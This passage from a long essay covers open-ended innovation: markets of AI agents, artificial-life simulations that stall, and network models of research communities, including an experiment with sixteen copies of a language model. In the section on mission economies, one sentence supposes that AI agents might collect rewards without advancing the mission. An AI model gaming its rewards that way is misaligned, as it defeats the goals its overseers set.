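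This limits Hayek's argument without refuting it, because firms still have to test their plans against their competitors'. It also matters for bounded tools, because most people in a firm may carry out set tasks as long as somebody there looks for opportunities. An economy of such firms could be undirected as a whole even though nearly all its members follow instructions. Hayek's and Polanyi's arguments therefore require purposeful members in many separate places, but they don't require every member to explore.

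### Markets of AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. The origin is intentional if people design the economy for a purpose, and spontaneous if it emerges as people adopt AI agents. Permeability is how much a sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other.

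A sealed market that researchers build for experiments would be intentional and impermeable. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without a change of course, a spontaneous and highly permeable one will emerge, with AI agents taking part in the existing economy. They worry about a failure like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers have linked to automated trading. A separate currency for agents might slow the spread of such a failure. But a completely sealed economy would be of little use, and no single actor can set the permeability, because it results from many people's choices.

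They also suggest using auctions to share resources fairly, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent would start with the same amount of virtual currency and bid for resources such as computing power or access to data. For example, if two users have 100 credits each, one might spend 80 on computing power while the other spends 60 on a data set and saves the rest. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would prefer the other's purchases and remaining credits to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets may not be enough, because more capable agents may bid more skilfully. People without an agent would also need another way to make their preferences count.

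Tomašev and colleagues propose "mission economies", which would direct markets of AI agents towards a shared goal, such as tackling climate change. Hayek distinguished a market, which serves many separate ends, from an organisation, in which everyone serves a single ranking of ends. A mission economy would fall between the two, since people would choose the goal and agents would compete to find the means. Tomašev and colleagues report that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many areas. Critics object that such policies oversimplify problems, rely too heavily on government, neglect some of the people and organisations involved, pick winners and have unintended consequences. AI agents might also find ways to collect rewards without advancing the mission. The paper gives no experimental results for its proposals and recommends small trials first, such as managing a university campus's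 energy grid.

Tomašev and colleagues want to reward useful work by passing credit back along the chain of agents that contributed to a result. This might help with underpriced knowledge when contributions are recent and easy to trace. It would help much less with a theory like relativity, because forty years and many other discoveries separated Einstein's theory from the atomic bomb. A mission currency has a similar limitation, because it pays for progress towards a goal that people have already chosen.

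The paper describes an agent as a language model combined with an ordinary program that keeps it running and on task. That is closer to a bounded tool than to a goal-directed explorer. Such tools could trade on behalf of people who supply the goals. But much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind consists in noticing opportunities that nobody has described yet. If the agents bid only for what their users request, the users still have to notice those opportunities themselves. The agents would need more freedom to choose what to pursue before they could take over that task.

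## Artificial populations that stop innovating, from 1990

Computer simulations can test whether a population would keep innovating without purposeful members, which markets and scientific communities can't do because their members have purposes. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life have built populations of simple programs that reproduce, mutate and compete without any aims in the ordinary sense. If variation, selection and inheritance were enough for open-endedness, some of these populations should have kept producing new kinds of things for as long as they ran. Most produced surprises early on and then levelled off.

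### Programs that copy themselves

In most early simulations of evolution, the researcher's code chose which designs to keep and copied them. The biologist Thomas Ray thought this kind of selection could never be as creative as natural selection. His paper *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a system in which the organisms are programs that copy themselves.

Tierra is a simulated computer with a memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, claims a free block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then starts running as a separate organism. The simulator gives each organism a little processor time in turn. When the shares are equal, programs that copy themselves in fewer steps leave more descendants. When the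 memory is about 80% full, a "reaper" starts deleting organisms. It usually deletes the oldest first, but organisms whose instructions fail move up the queue.

Variation comes from random errors, including about one altered bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that an organism copies. In ordinary machine code, almost any such error breaks the program. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions and let programs find places in the code by pattern instead of by numerical address. An organism reaches its copying routine by searching nearby memory for a particular sequence of markers. It can run the code in another organism's block but can't write there.

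This last rule had consequences that Ray had not designed. A single altered bit in the middle of the ancestor can make an organism treat that point as its end. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but when they search for the markers of a copying routine, they may find a neighbour's and run it. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Some organisms with 79 instructions then became resistant to parasites, and a parasite with 51 instructions evaded the resistance. Later, "hyper-parasites" captured the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants included organisms that could reproduce only in groups, and then cheats that invaded the groups.

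Longer runs make it hard to accept Ray's description of all this as open-ended evolution. According to *Macro-Evolution*, an account of these runs on Ray's website, organisms usually grew to a plateau in the upper hundreds of instructions when the settings favoured large size, though in one run they passed 23,000. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity in a run whose settings favoured neither large nor small organisms, and found that the organisms became longer but no more complex. This was only one run, but it shows why we shouldn't treat growth in size as innovation.

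Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, rewards organisms with extra processor time for performing certain calculations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues report that populations often evolved complex logic functions, which required many instructions to work together, by building on simpler functions, provided that selection favoured those too. The first organisms to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. This is strong evidence that selection can build complex features in small steps. But the experimenters wrote the list of rewarded calculations, so organisms that can already perform all of them get no reward for inventing another.

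### Measuring whether adaptation continues

It is hard to tell by watching a simulation whether it is still producing useful innovations or just changing at random. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They assume that an innovation matters if it lasts longer than chance would explain. The method works as follows:

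1. Choose the components to track, such as genes, whole genotypes or families of species.
2. Give each component i a counter, aᵢ, which rises by 1 at every time step at which the component exists. This is its activity.
3. Count the components present at time t. This is the diversity, D(t).
4. Add up the activities of those components to get the cumulative activity, A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t). Dividing by D(t) gives the mean activity.
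5. Run a neutral copy of the system alongside it. The copy has the same births, deaths and mutation rate, but it picks at random which individuals reproduce and die.
6. Find the level of activity at which a component is equally likely to come from either run, and take a narrow window around it. The new activity, A_new(t), is the sum of the activities inside this window divided by D(t). It shows whether components are currently passing the point at which chance stops being a good explanation of their survival.
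7. Subtract the neutral copy's mean and new activity from the real system's.

Suppose we record which genotypes exist at six moments.

| Genotype | Records at which it exists | Activity at record 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 and 2 | none (extinct) |
| C | 3 to 6 | 4 |
| D | 4 | none (extinct) |
| E | 5 and 6 | 2 |

At record 6, the diversity is 3, the cumulative activity is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12, and the mean activity is 4. Suppose the neutral copy then contains three genotypes with activities of 3, 2 and 1, so its mean is 2. Subtracting this from 4 leaves a mean activity of 2 that chance doesn't explain. If the window runs from 3.5 to 4.5, only C is inside it, and the new activity is 4/3, or about 1.3. The neutral copy has nothing in the window, so we subtract zero. At record 7, C's activity is 5 and E's is 3, so the new activity falls to zero. If E survives until record 8, it enters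 the window and the new activity is positive again.

Bedau and colleagues distinguish three classes by their trend over a long run. In class 1, adaptive activity does not exceed that of the neutral copy. In class 2, new components keep proving useful, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits, as they would if each successful genotype replaced an older one. In class 3, new components keep proving useful and diversity keeps growing.

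Bedau and colleagues applied the method to Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to evolving strings of letters. Echo was in class 1 when mutation was very rare or almost certain, and reached class 2 at some intermediate settings, but it never reached class 3. The fossil record reached class 3 in two data sets, one of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. The fossil record has no neutral copy, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils had already shown its adaptive value. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which can make diversity seem to grow.

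The test also turned out to be too easy to pass. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley kept building toy models until they showed unbounded activity. Their success was so underwhelming that Maley concluded the statistics must leave out part of open-endedness.

Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, sets out a stricter version. "Tokyo type 1" is the field's name for the continual appearance of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The procedure has five steps:

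1. Check whether cumulative activity keeps growing.
2. Recalculate activity by subtracting the neutral copy component by component, and regularly reset the copy to match the real population so that the two don't drift apart.
3. Check whether the corrected total and median activity keep growing and new activity stays positive.
4. Check whether complexity keeps increasing when the system gets more room, such as a larger population.
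5. Measure how quickly it increases.

Channon reports that Stout and Spector tried and failed to make the corrected statistics classify plainly lifeless systems as unbounded, so the correction probably removes many false positives. Channon's own Geb, in which agents controlled by neural networks evolve on a grid, is the only self-contained artificial system that has passed the third step. Geb also passed the fourth, but its complexity grew only with the logarithm of its size limits. Channon estimates that a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce individuals with about 53 active genes, while mice, humans and the worm *C. elegans* each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. It is also hard to see what Geb's agents have learned to do after the early stages, so the evidence that they keep innovating is almost entirely statistical.

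### Four proposed conditions

The activity statistics can detect that a system has stalled, but they don't explain why. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolving system must meet:

1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to build and maintain a working reproductive system.
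2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. The possible size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley don't include competition for the highest score among their four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. They argue that nobody knows in advance which designs will lead to later discoveries, so ranking designs may eliminate the useful ones. They leave open whether the four conditions are also sufficient.

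To test the second condition, they built a world called Chromaria. Each creature is a coloured shape with a neural network that senses nearby colours. It starts at the centre of the world and has one chance to settle somewhere that roughly matches its own colours. If it succeeds, it joins the queue to reproduce and its body stays where it is. Later creatures can settle on it, so when a new colour evolves, it creates new places to live.

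Soros and Stanley removed this possibility by preventing creatures from sensing one another, so they could sense only the white background and a coloured border. They ran each version five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the restricted ones. The variance in the creatures' positions as they moved about averaged 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the restricted runs of one world, and 1,579 and 625 respectively in the other.

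This is good evidence that organisms in Chromaria need to create opportunities for one another. But the restriction also directly removed most of the places where organisms could settle, so a large effect is not surprising. The experiment didn't show that the normal runs would keep innovating indefinitely, and it didn't test the other three conditions.

The third condition bears most directly on whether the members of a population must be agents. Soros and Stanley argue that if individuals didn't choose their own interactions, something else would have to choose for them, and it would need to know about opportunities that mostly didn't exist when the search began. This resembles Hayek's argument that a central planner can't have the knowledge people use to make their own plans. But a creature in Chromaria only moves and settles in response to colours, which is far less than choosing a research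 question. So even if the third condition is right, it doesn't require goal-directed explorers.

### The record since 2024

*Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Artificial Life*, describes new results from two systems. In Genelife, a grid of cells whose genomes determine how they change, new activity stayed positive under several settings. In Stringmol, a population of self-copying strings, organisms found a range of ways to resist parasites. In another article in the issue, Bedau argues that the field still has few agreed examples of open-ended evolution to compare new systems with.

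*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models that address the fourth condition by letting organisms be structures of any size. In the latest version, an organism is a connected group of cells on a grid, and each cell has one of 1,000 types. There are a million ways to fill two given cells and a billion ways to fill three, so the number of possible structures grows rapidly with size. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a seemingly random number, gives each structure a score. When two structures compete, the higher-scoring one is copied over the other, with some errors.

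In the original version, any two structures on the grid could compete, and a single pattern usually took over. Horiguchi and Sayama found that larger structures evolved when only structures near each other could compete. Variety was greatest when about 40% of contests were decided by which two structures met, instead of by each structure's own score. No pattern could then beat all the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. But when every contest was decided by which two structures met, structures stayed small.

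Horiguchi and Sayama also tested whether the original version would do better with more space. On grids up to 300 cells wide, structures stayed at about two or three cells, although new patterns kept appearing throughout 20,000 steps. On larger grids, a single structure often grew to tens of thousands of cells and took over reproduction. This happened in seven of ten runs on grids 400 cells wide. Each contest starts from a randomly chosen cell, so larger structures compete more often and get more chances to copy themselves. On small grids, the edges cut off growing structures before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, one structure took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids.

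In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (March 2026), de Pinho and Sinapayen applied the first three steps of Channon's procedure to the Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents move around a grid, eat one another and clone themselves. They inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the number of offspring they can have at once. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene, and ran the simulation 20 times for 2 million steps each.

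In the first step, cumulative activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8, which De Pinho and Sinapayen call a partial pass. The second step only calculates the corrected statistics, so a system can't pass or fail it. All 20 runs failed the third step because new activity was almost always zero, and the corrected total and median activity levelled off or fell. The growth in 8 runs in the first step is therefore no evidence of continuing adaptation. De Pinho and Sinapayen point out that they judged the curves by eye, and that the simulation might do better with other settings or if they tracked individuals or species instead of genes.

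### Why the populations stall

The simplest explanation is that these systems have a fixed space of possibilities. In the Tree of Life Simulation, for example, speed can take any positive value, but agents can't evolve a kind of trait that the programmer left out. In *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, Adler (2026) distinguishes systems that move through a fixed set of possibilities from those whose products change what can happen next. In his simulation, longer-lived patterns became more common, but variety fell. He accepts that this shows selection, not open-endedness. A large space of possibilities isn't enough either. Ray argued that Tierra's instructions could in principle support organisms of any complexity, because similar instruction sets can carry out any computation. But most of that space may be out of reach if each step has to help an organism reproduce.

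Another explanation is that the environment gives organisms too little to adapt to. Taylor argues in *Creativity in Evolution* that the theory behind systems like Tierra usually neglects the design of environments and of interactions between individuals. The Chromaria experiment supports this. But Tierra's organisms did create opportunities for one another, since parasites depended on hosts and hyper-parasites on parasites, and innovation still levelled off. The interactions probably have to keep leading to new kinds of interaction, which is harder to arrange.

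The systems may also be too small or have run too briefly. Evolution on Earth had billions of years and enormous populations, so a simulation that looks stagnant might only be slow. But in the original version of the latest Hash Chemistry model, extra space often led to a monopoly, and Geb would need an impractically large world to reach even modest complexity. More computing power alone seems unlikely to solve the problem in these designs.

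Some systems may be more innovative than the measurements suggest. Researchers must choose the components before calculating activity statistics, so they may miss new kinds of component. Bedau and colleagues recognised this but thought that major innovations would often leave traces at lower levels, as the origin of multicellular life would in a record of cell types. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues object that the choice of components is arbitrary and that components can acquire new functions. Soros and Stanley note that researchers disagree about whether a gene's survival shows that it is beneficial. They also think open-endedness is possible without the competition for survival that the statistics track.

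More fundamentally, it is unclear whether any general measure could work. In the small Hash Chemistry worlds, the number of patterns kept rising while their size stayed the same, so whether these worlds count as open-ended depends on which we measure. Counting new patterns also does not show whether an observer could learn anything from them, which Hughes and colleagues' definition requires. Stepney and Hickinbotham, who studied Stringmol, recommend starting with general measures and then designing others for the particular innovations that appear. This is sensible, but it makes systems harder to compare and relies on people to notice what is new.

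The failures are real despite these doubts. Researchers can look at what most of these systems produce, and nobody claims that any of them matches life on Earth. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, concludes that variation, heredity and selection are sufficient for a limited type of evolution but not for open-ended evolution. The simulations support this, since they have all three and usually stall, but they don't yet show what else is needed.

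### Open-endedness that evolves

Perhaps nobody can supply the missing ingredients at the start. López-Díaz and colleagues attribute to Pattee and Sayama the view that evolution itself produces the capacity for open-endedness. On this view, organisms develop new mechanisms, such as language, that make later evolution more open-ended. In the 2024 special issue, Borg and colleagues make a related case about culture and suggest that only humans have cumulative culture without a known limit.

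In Tierra, parasites copied code so inaccurately that they moved pieces of it between organisms, and Ray found that evolution could then continue without the mutations he had programmed. The population had evolved its own source of variation, but it had no new way to select or store the results, so it still levelled off.

Human researchers can change all of these things. They invent instruments and notations, and revise which results they think are worth keeping. Channon's procedure is for self-contained systems, which excludes those in which people keep evaluating the results. So the failures of artificial life are a reason to doubt that bounded AI tools would sustain open-ended research if left running under a fixed test of success. They are much weaker evidence against bounded tools when the people selecting the results keep changing what they look for.

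## Who talks to whom in a research community, from 1990

The people who select results also learn from one another. If they all hear the same evidence at the same time, they may all abandon an idea at once. Since 1990, philosophers of science have used mathematical models to study how a community can avoid this. Some models concern what researchers get credit for, and others how much researchers hear of one another's results.

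### Credit and the division of labour

In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 they had abandoned the theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that a single experiment, at noon on one day in 1787, lowered its probability from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had worked on the more probable theory, all of them would have switched from phlogiston to its rival when the news arrived. Kitcher thought such a community would be badly run, because when the evidence is so evenly balanced, it is better for some people to work on each theory.

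He then asked what could make them do so, using the example of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Suppose there are 16 chemists and at most one of the methods can succeed. With unlimited staff, crystallography would succeed with probability 0.5 and model building with probability 0.3. Each extra person helps less than the one before. In one of Kitcher's formulas, a method that would succeed with probability p given unlimited staff succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)) when n people use it. The table uses k = 0.5.

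| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model building | Chance that somebody finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses the more promising method | 16 | 0 | 50.0% |
| A planner finds the best division | 9 | 7 | 78.5% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 10 | 6 | 78.2% |

The prize goes to whoever finds the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all 16 chemists use crystallography, each has a 3.1% chance of winning. The first to switch to model building has no rivals there and an 11.8% chance. Others follow until ten are left in crystallography. Nobody then gains by switching, because a crystallographer's chance would fall from 5.0% to 4.2% and a model builder's from 4.8% to 4.5%. The chemists who want the prize therefore do almost as well as the planner, although none of them is trying to help the community.

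Kitcher got a similar result for theories. Let u₁ be the value of everyone working on the true theory, and −u₁ the value of everyone working on the false one. Let u₂ be the value of dividing the community and settling the question, and p the probability that the true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Dividing the community is better when pu₂ is greater than u₁ times the difference between the theories' probabilities of being true. If those probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and p is 0.5, dividing is better when u₂ is more than 4% of u₁.

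Ambition doesn't always divide researchers well among methods, because some methods achieve little until enough people use them. Suppose 40 chemists use crystallography and each has a 1.25% chance of winning the prize. If model building needs ten people to reach its full potential, a chemist who switched alone might have only a 0.84% chance, so nobody would switch. But if the head of a laboratory moved five people together, each might have a 3% chance. Kitcher concluded that a community can benefit from some "local autocracy". Coase similarly described firms as islands of planning within a market.

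Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used the same approach to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this priority rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, as is typical in science. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objected that the argument assumes findings can be replicated. If many published findings are wrong, a second study is valuable, but the priority rule discourages it. The protein researchers in Hill and Stein's data kept most of their citations when they came second, so the rule is also less strict in practice than in the models.

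Kitcher's chemists need to want something, but his planner could get an even better result by assigning nine bounded tools to one method and seven to the other. The planner, however, has to know how likely each method is to succeed and how quickly it responds to extra staff. The prize-seekers need much the same information. Kitcher replied that scientists often have a rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method, and that his probabilities idealise such judgements. That is plausible for established methods, but people mostly have to learn how good new ones are by trying them.

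### Zollman's model

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied a community that learns in this way, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In a medical version of it, doctors can treat a disease with an old drug, A, or a new drug, B. They know that A works half the time. B works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and they don't know which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Each round then works as follows:

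1. Doctors whose belief in B is above 0.5 prescribe B, and the others prescribe A.
2. Each doctor treats a fixed number of patients and counts the successes.
3. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

No doctor prescribes the drug they think is worse just to learn about it. The doctors already know how well A works, so only patients who take B provide useful evidence. If every doctor comes to prefer A, that evidence stops, and the community can never correct itself even if B is better.

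Suppose B really works 60% of the time, and the doctors know that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. A success is then 1.5 times as likely if B is the better drug, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is the worse one. After s successes and f failures with B,

new odds that B is better = old odds × 1.5^(s − f).

Six doctors each treat ten patients. Only doctors 1 and 4 prefer B at first. Doctor 1 is unlucky and has three successes, while doctor 4 has the expected six. The last two columns compare a fully connected group, where everyone sees all the results, with a ring, where each doctor sees only the results of the doctors on either side.

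| Doctor | Belief in B at first | Successes with B | New belief, fully connected | New belief, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.40 | none tried | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.40 | none tried | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 6 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.40 | none tried | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.40 | none tried | 0.23 | 0.12 |

In the fully connected group, every doctor sees nine successes and eleven failures and so divides their odds by 1.5², or 2.25. Doctor 4's odds fall from 1.86 to 0.83, a belief of 0.45. All six doctors now prefer A, and nobody will try B again.

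In the ring, doctor 4 doesn't see doctor 1's results and becomes more confident in B. Doctors 3 and 5 see doctor 4's results and switch to B. If every later batch of ten patients has six successes, doctors 2 and 6 will switch in round five and doctor 1 in round six. This outcome depends on luck, since doctor 4 could also have had a bad first round.

The fully connected group settles on the worse drug even though each doctor draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then does what seems best for the patients. So checking each member separately would not reveal the problem, whether the members are doctors or AI systems.

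Zollman simulated networks of three to ten members, as well as every possible network of six. Groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better option but took longer. He described this as a trade-off between reliability and speed.

Research on stomach ulcers may be a real example. A 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they concentrated on acid as the cause of ulcers. The study was flawed, but the consensus lasted until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work on bacteria in the 1980s. If fewer researchers had known about the 1954 study, some might have kept testing the bacterial theory. We can't check this, and they might also have missed other, correct studies.

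In 2010 Zollman showed that extreme starting beliefs, like limited communication, can keep both options under test, because members who hold them take longer to change their minds. But combining the two can prevent the group from ever agreeing. As Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* page quotes him, "Both together make the diversity too stable". A community needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options and then gives way to agreement.

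### When fewer connections help

The case for limiting communication depended heavily on the settings used in the model. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 runs of the model for each of many other settings. With ten members who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage in reliability was below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared once that success rate reached 52.5%.

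The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 members and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring chose correctly in every run but took 1,977 rounds. Few communities would wait a hundred times as long to avoid an error that happens less than 1% of the time.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that fewer connections help only when learning is difficult, which happens when the options are nearly equal, the group is small, or each round produces little data. In these cases a short run of bad luck can mislead everyone. They never found the fully connected group to be more reliable in this version of the model, so the benefit of fewer connections may persist in easier cases but be too small to detect.

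Their results are a good reason not to treat isolation as a general remedy, but a weaker reason to think the problem is rare, since researchers at the edge of a field may often have small teams, little data and theories that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know which real communities match which settings.

Changing how members behave can reverse the effect. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, each member usually takes the option that has done best so far but sometimes tries the other one. The ring earns more when members rarely experiment, but the fully connected group earns more when they experiment often, because they keep producing evidence about both options. Rosenstock and colleagues found that these differences, too, shrink when the better option is easier to recognise.

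### Experiments with people

Zollman's doctors choose between two options, but researchers often have a very large number to choose from. Researchers therefore also study searches on "rugged landscapes", where each point is a possible solution and its height is its value. A searcher can get stuck on a low peak, like the grasshopper in Alchian's comparison. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching such landscapes. Well-connected groups spread good solutions quickly but often settled on a mediocre one, and groups with fewer connections did better in the long run.

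Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested this on people in 256 online experiments with groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, players chose a point on a map and learned how many points it was worth. They also saw their neighbours' choices and scores. Each player had three neighbours in all eight networks, but the average number of steps information needed to travel between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87.

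Groups in networks with shorter paths scored higher, even on complex landscapes, the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicted. Mason and Watts attributed this to people copying their neighbours only partially and imprecisely, which kept the group diverse even when information spread quickly.

The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of the games. Each additional step of average distance was associated with a loss of 4.65 points. If we count every game separately, chance would produce a slope that large only about 1% of the time. But there were only eight networks, and when He and colleagues averaged the games on each network, that probability rose to about 8%.

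Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that both results can be right. They simulated 100 searchers, who each looked at three contacts at a time and considered either the best or the most common solution among them. If that solution was better than their own, searchers adopted it. Otherwise they tried a small change to their own. On complex landscapes, groups did better with fewer connections when searchers considered the best solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but better with more connections when they considered the most common one. Considering the most common solution slowed copying, which gave the group more time to explore, and the connections then helped good solutions spread.

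This fits Mason and Watts's experiment, whose human players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three neighbours shared. But Barkoczi and Galesic noticed this afterwards and did not know exactly which strategies the players had used.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems and adopted another's solution only if it was better than their own. Under this rule, groups consistently found better solutions when their networks spread information less efficiently.

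*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates groups whose members can copy one another or combine their different skills to find solutions that none of them would find alone. These groups do better with fewer connections when members mostly copy, and with more when they mostly collaborate. Well-connected groups can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

Citing these studies as evidence that sparse networks suit hard problems is therefore misleading. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, list Mason and Watts's experiment in support of that view, although its result was the opposite. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments in which partially connected groups were better at combining separately developed inventions.

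### Sixteen copies of a language model

In July 2026, He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's experiment with language models. Each group consisted of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They used the original eight networks and 60 new landscapes at three levels of difficulty, for 480 games per version of the instructions. In every round, each copy received its own history and those of its three neighbours, then chose a point. Its instructions were to maximise its own total score.

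The copies started at the centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. That is a reasonable place for one searcher to start, but when 16 start there, the group learns the value of only one point. The instructions told each copy that it was part of a network, but not to coordinate with the others. He and colleagues suggest that the model didn't consider where the other copies would start, though they can't rule out a simple preference for the middle.

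They then added one sentence to the first round's instructions, telling each copy to pick its first point at random. This raised the average score per round by 9.44 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points on average, so the added sentence affected scores in this task more than the choice of network did.

The network had a clear effect on the language models only when they started at random. Each additional step of average distance was then associated with a loss of 1.37 points. Without the added sentence, the estimated loss was 0.41 points, which chance could easily explain. Even with random starts, the effect appeared only in the average over all 15 rounds and had disappeared by the last one. Fewer connections were no more useful on complex landscapes than on simple ones.

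The groups' copying helps explain this, because it hardly matters who is connected to whom once everyone is searching the same place. He and his colleagues counted a choice as copying if it was within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, the models copied 77% of the time with the original instructions and 86% with random starts, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the models' choices were two or three squares apart on average, while people's were still ten squares apart.

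Frequent copying explains only part of the language models' weaker results. He and his colleagues also tested two conventional search programs, which estimate the height of the landscape from the points seen so far and choose the next point by a formula. These copied about 75% of the time, yet they found a point worth at least 99 in 91–99% of games, depending on the difficulty. The language models did so in 25–54% of games with the original instructions and in 62–76% with random starts. The correlation between how often members copied and how well they scored was 0.87 to 0.90 for the search programs, 0.69 for people, and 0.25 for the language models with the original instructions. The language models seem to have copied their neighbours' positions without giving enough weight to their neighbours' scores.

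The experiment used one model, one set of instructions and one kind of task, and newer models may behave differently. But it shows that adding copies of a model doesn't necessarily add variety, a problem that also affects what models write. It also shows that bounded search programs can outperform language models when the map and the scoring are fixed and neither has to decide what is worth looking for.

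### Keeping options open for long enough

Limiting communication preserves diversity by withholding useful evidence when good evidence is scarce. In medicine, this can keep patients on a treatment that somebody has already shown to be worse than the alternative. Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better to have members who keep testing both options, or to require a certain amount of data before the community accepts or rejects a theory.

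Stubborn researchers can do some of this testing. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently strong arguments that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought the community was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. In simulations, a mild tendency to favour evidence for one's existing beliefs can help a group for the same reason, and so can moderate distrust between two parts of a community. But distrust would be an odd research policy to recommend, and too much of either can split the community permanently, leaving some members testing a bad theory for ever.

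Funders can also encourage exploration by supporting some work on approaches that few people are pursuing. Without that support, each researcher would prefer somebody else to test an unpopular theory, because those who test it bear most of the burden while everyone benefits from what they learn. Polanyi's doubts about central direction apply here too, since funders might misjudge the balance within a field. But they don't have to predict which approach will succeed, only notice when hardly anybody is testing one that still has a reasonable chance.

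A community can also make better use of the diversity it already has. Companies often read academic research without publishing their own. In simulations, the academics have less evidence and so keep testing more options, but the companies learn the most because they see everyone's results. Requiring companies to share their findings would let the academics benefit too, though it might also make the community agree sooner. Similarly, when a dominant group ignores the work of a marginalised one, the marginalised researchers can learn from everybody and tend to reach more accurate beliefs, so promoting their work would help the dominant group.

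AI tools make some of this much easier. An operator can assign a tenth of them to the less promising theory and reduce that share as evidence accumulates, and the tools don't need ambition or stubbornness to keep working on it. But the operator has to know that the theory exists and that it deserves a tenth of the effort. The doctors in Zollman's model can't propose a third drug, and the players in Mason and Watts's game can't change the map. After 1954, a funder listing promising theories of ulcers might have left out bacteria.

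## Which groups are agents, from 2002

A funder who pays for some work on each theory has a plan for the community, and the researchers may have their own plans, but it is less clear when the community itself has one. When we say that a company wants to expand or that doctors have changed their minds about ulcers, we often mean only that most of the people involved do or have. A group agent is a group organised so that it holds goals and judgements itself and acts on them. Since 2002, much of the debate about which groups qualify has concerned a problem with majority voting.

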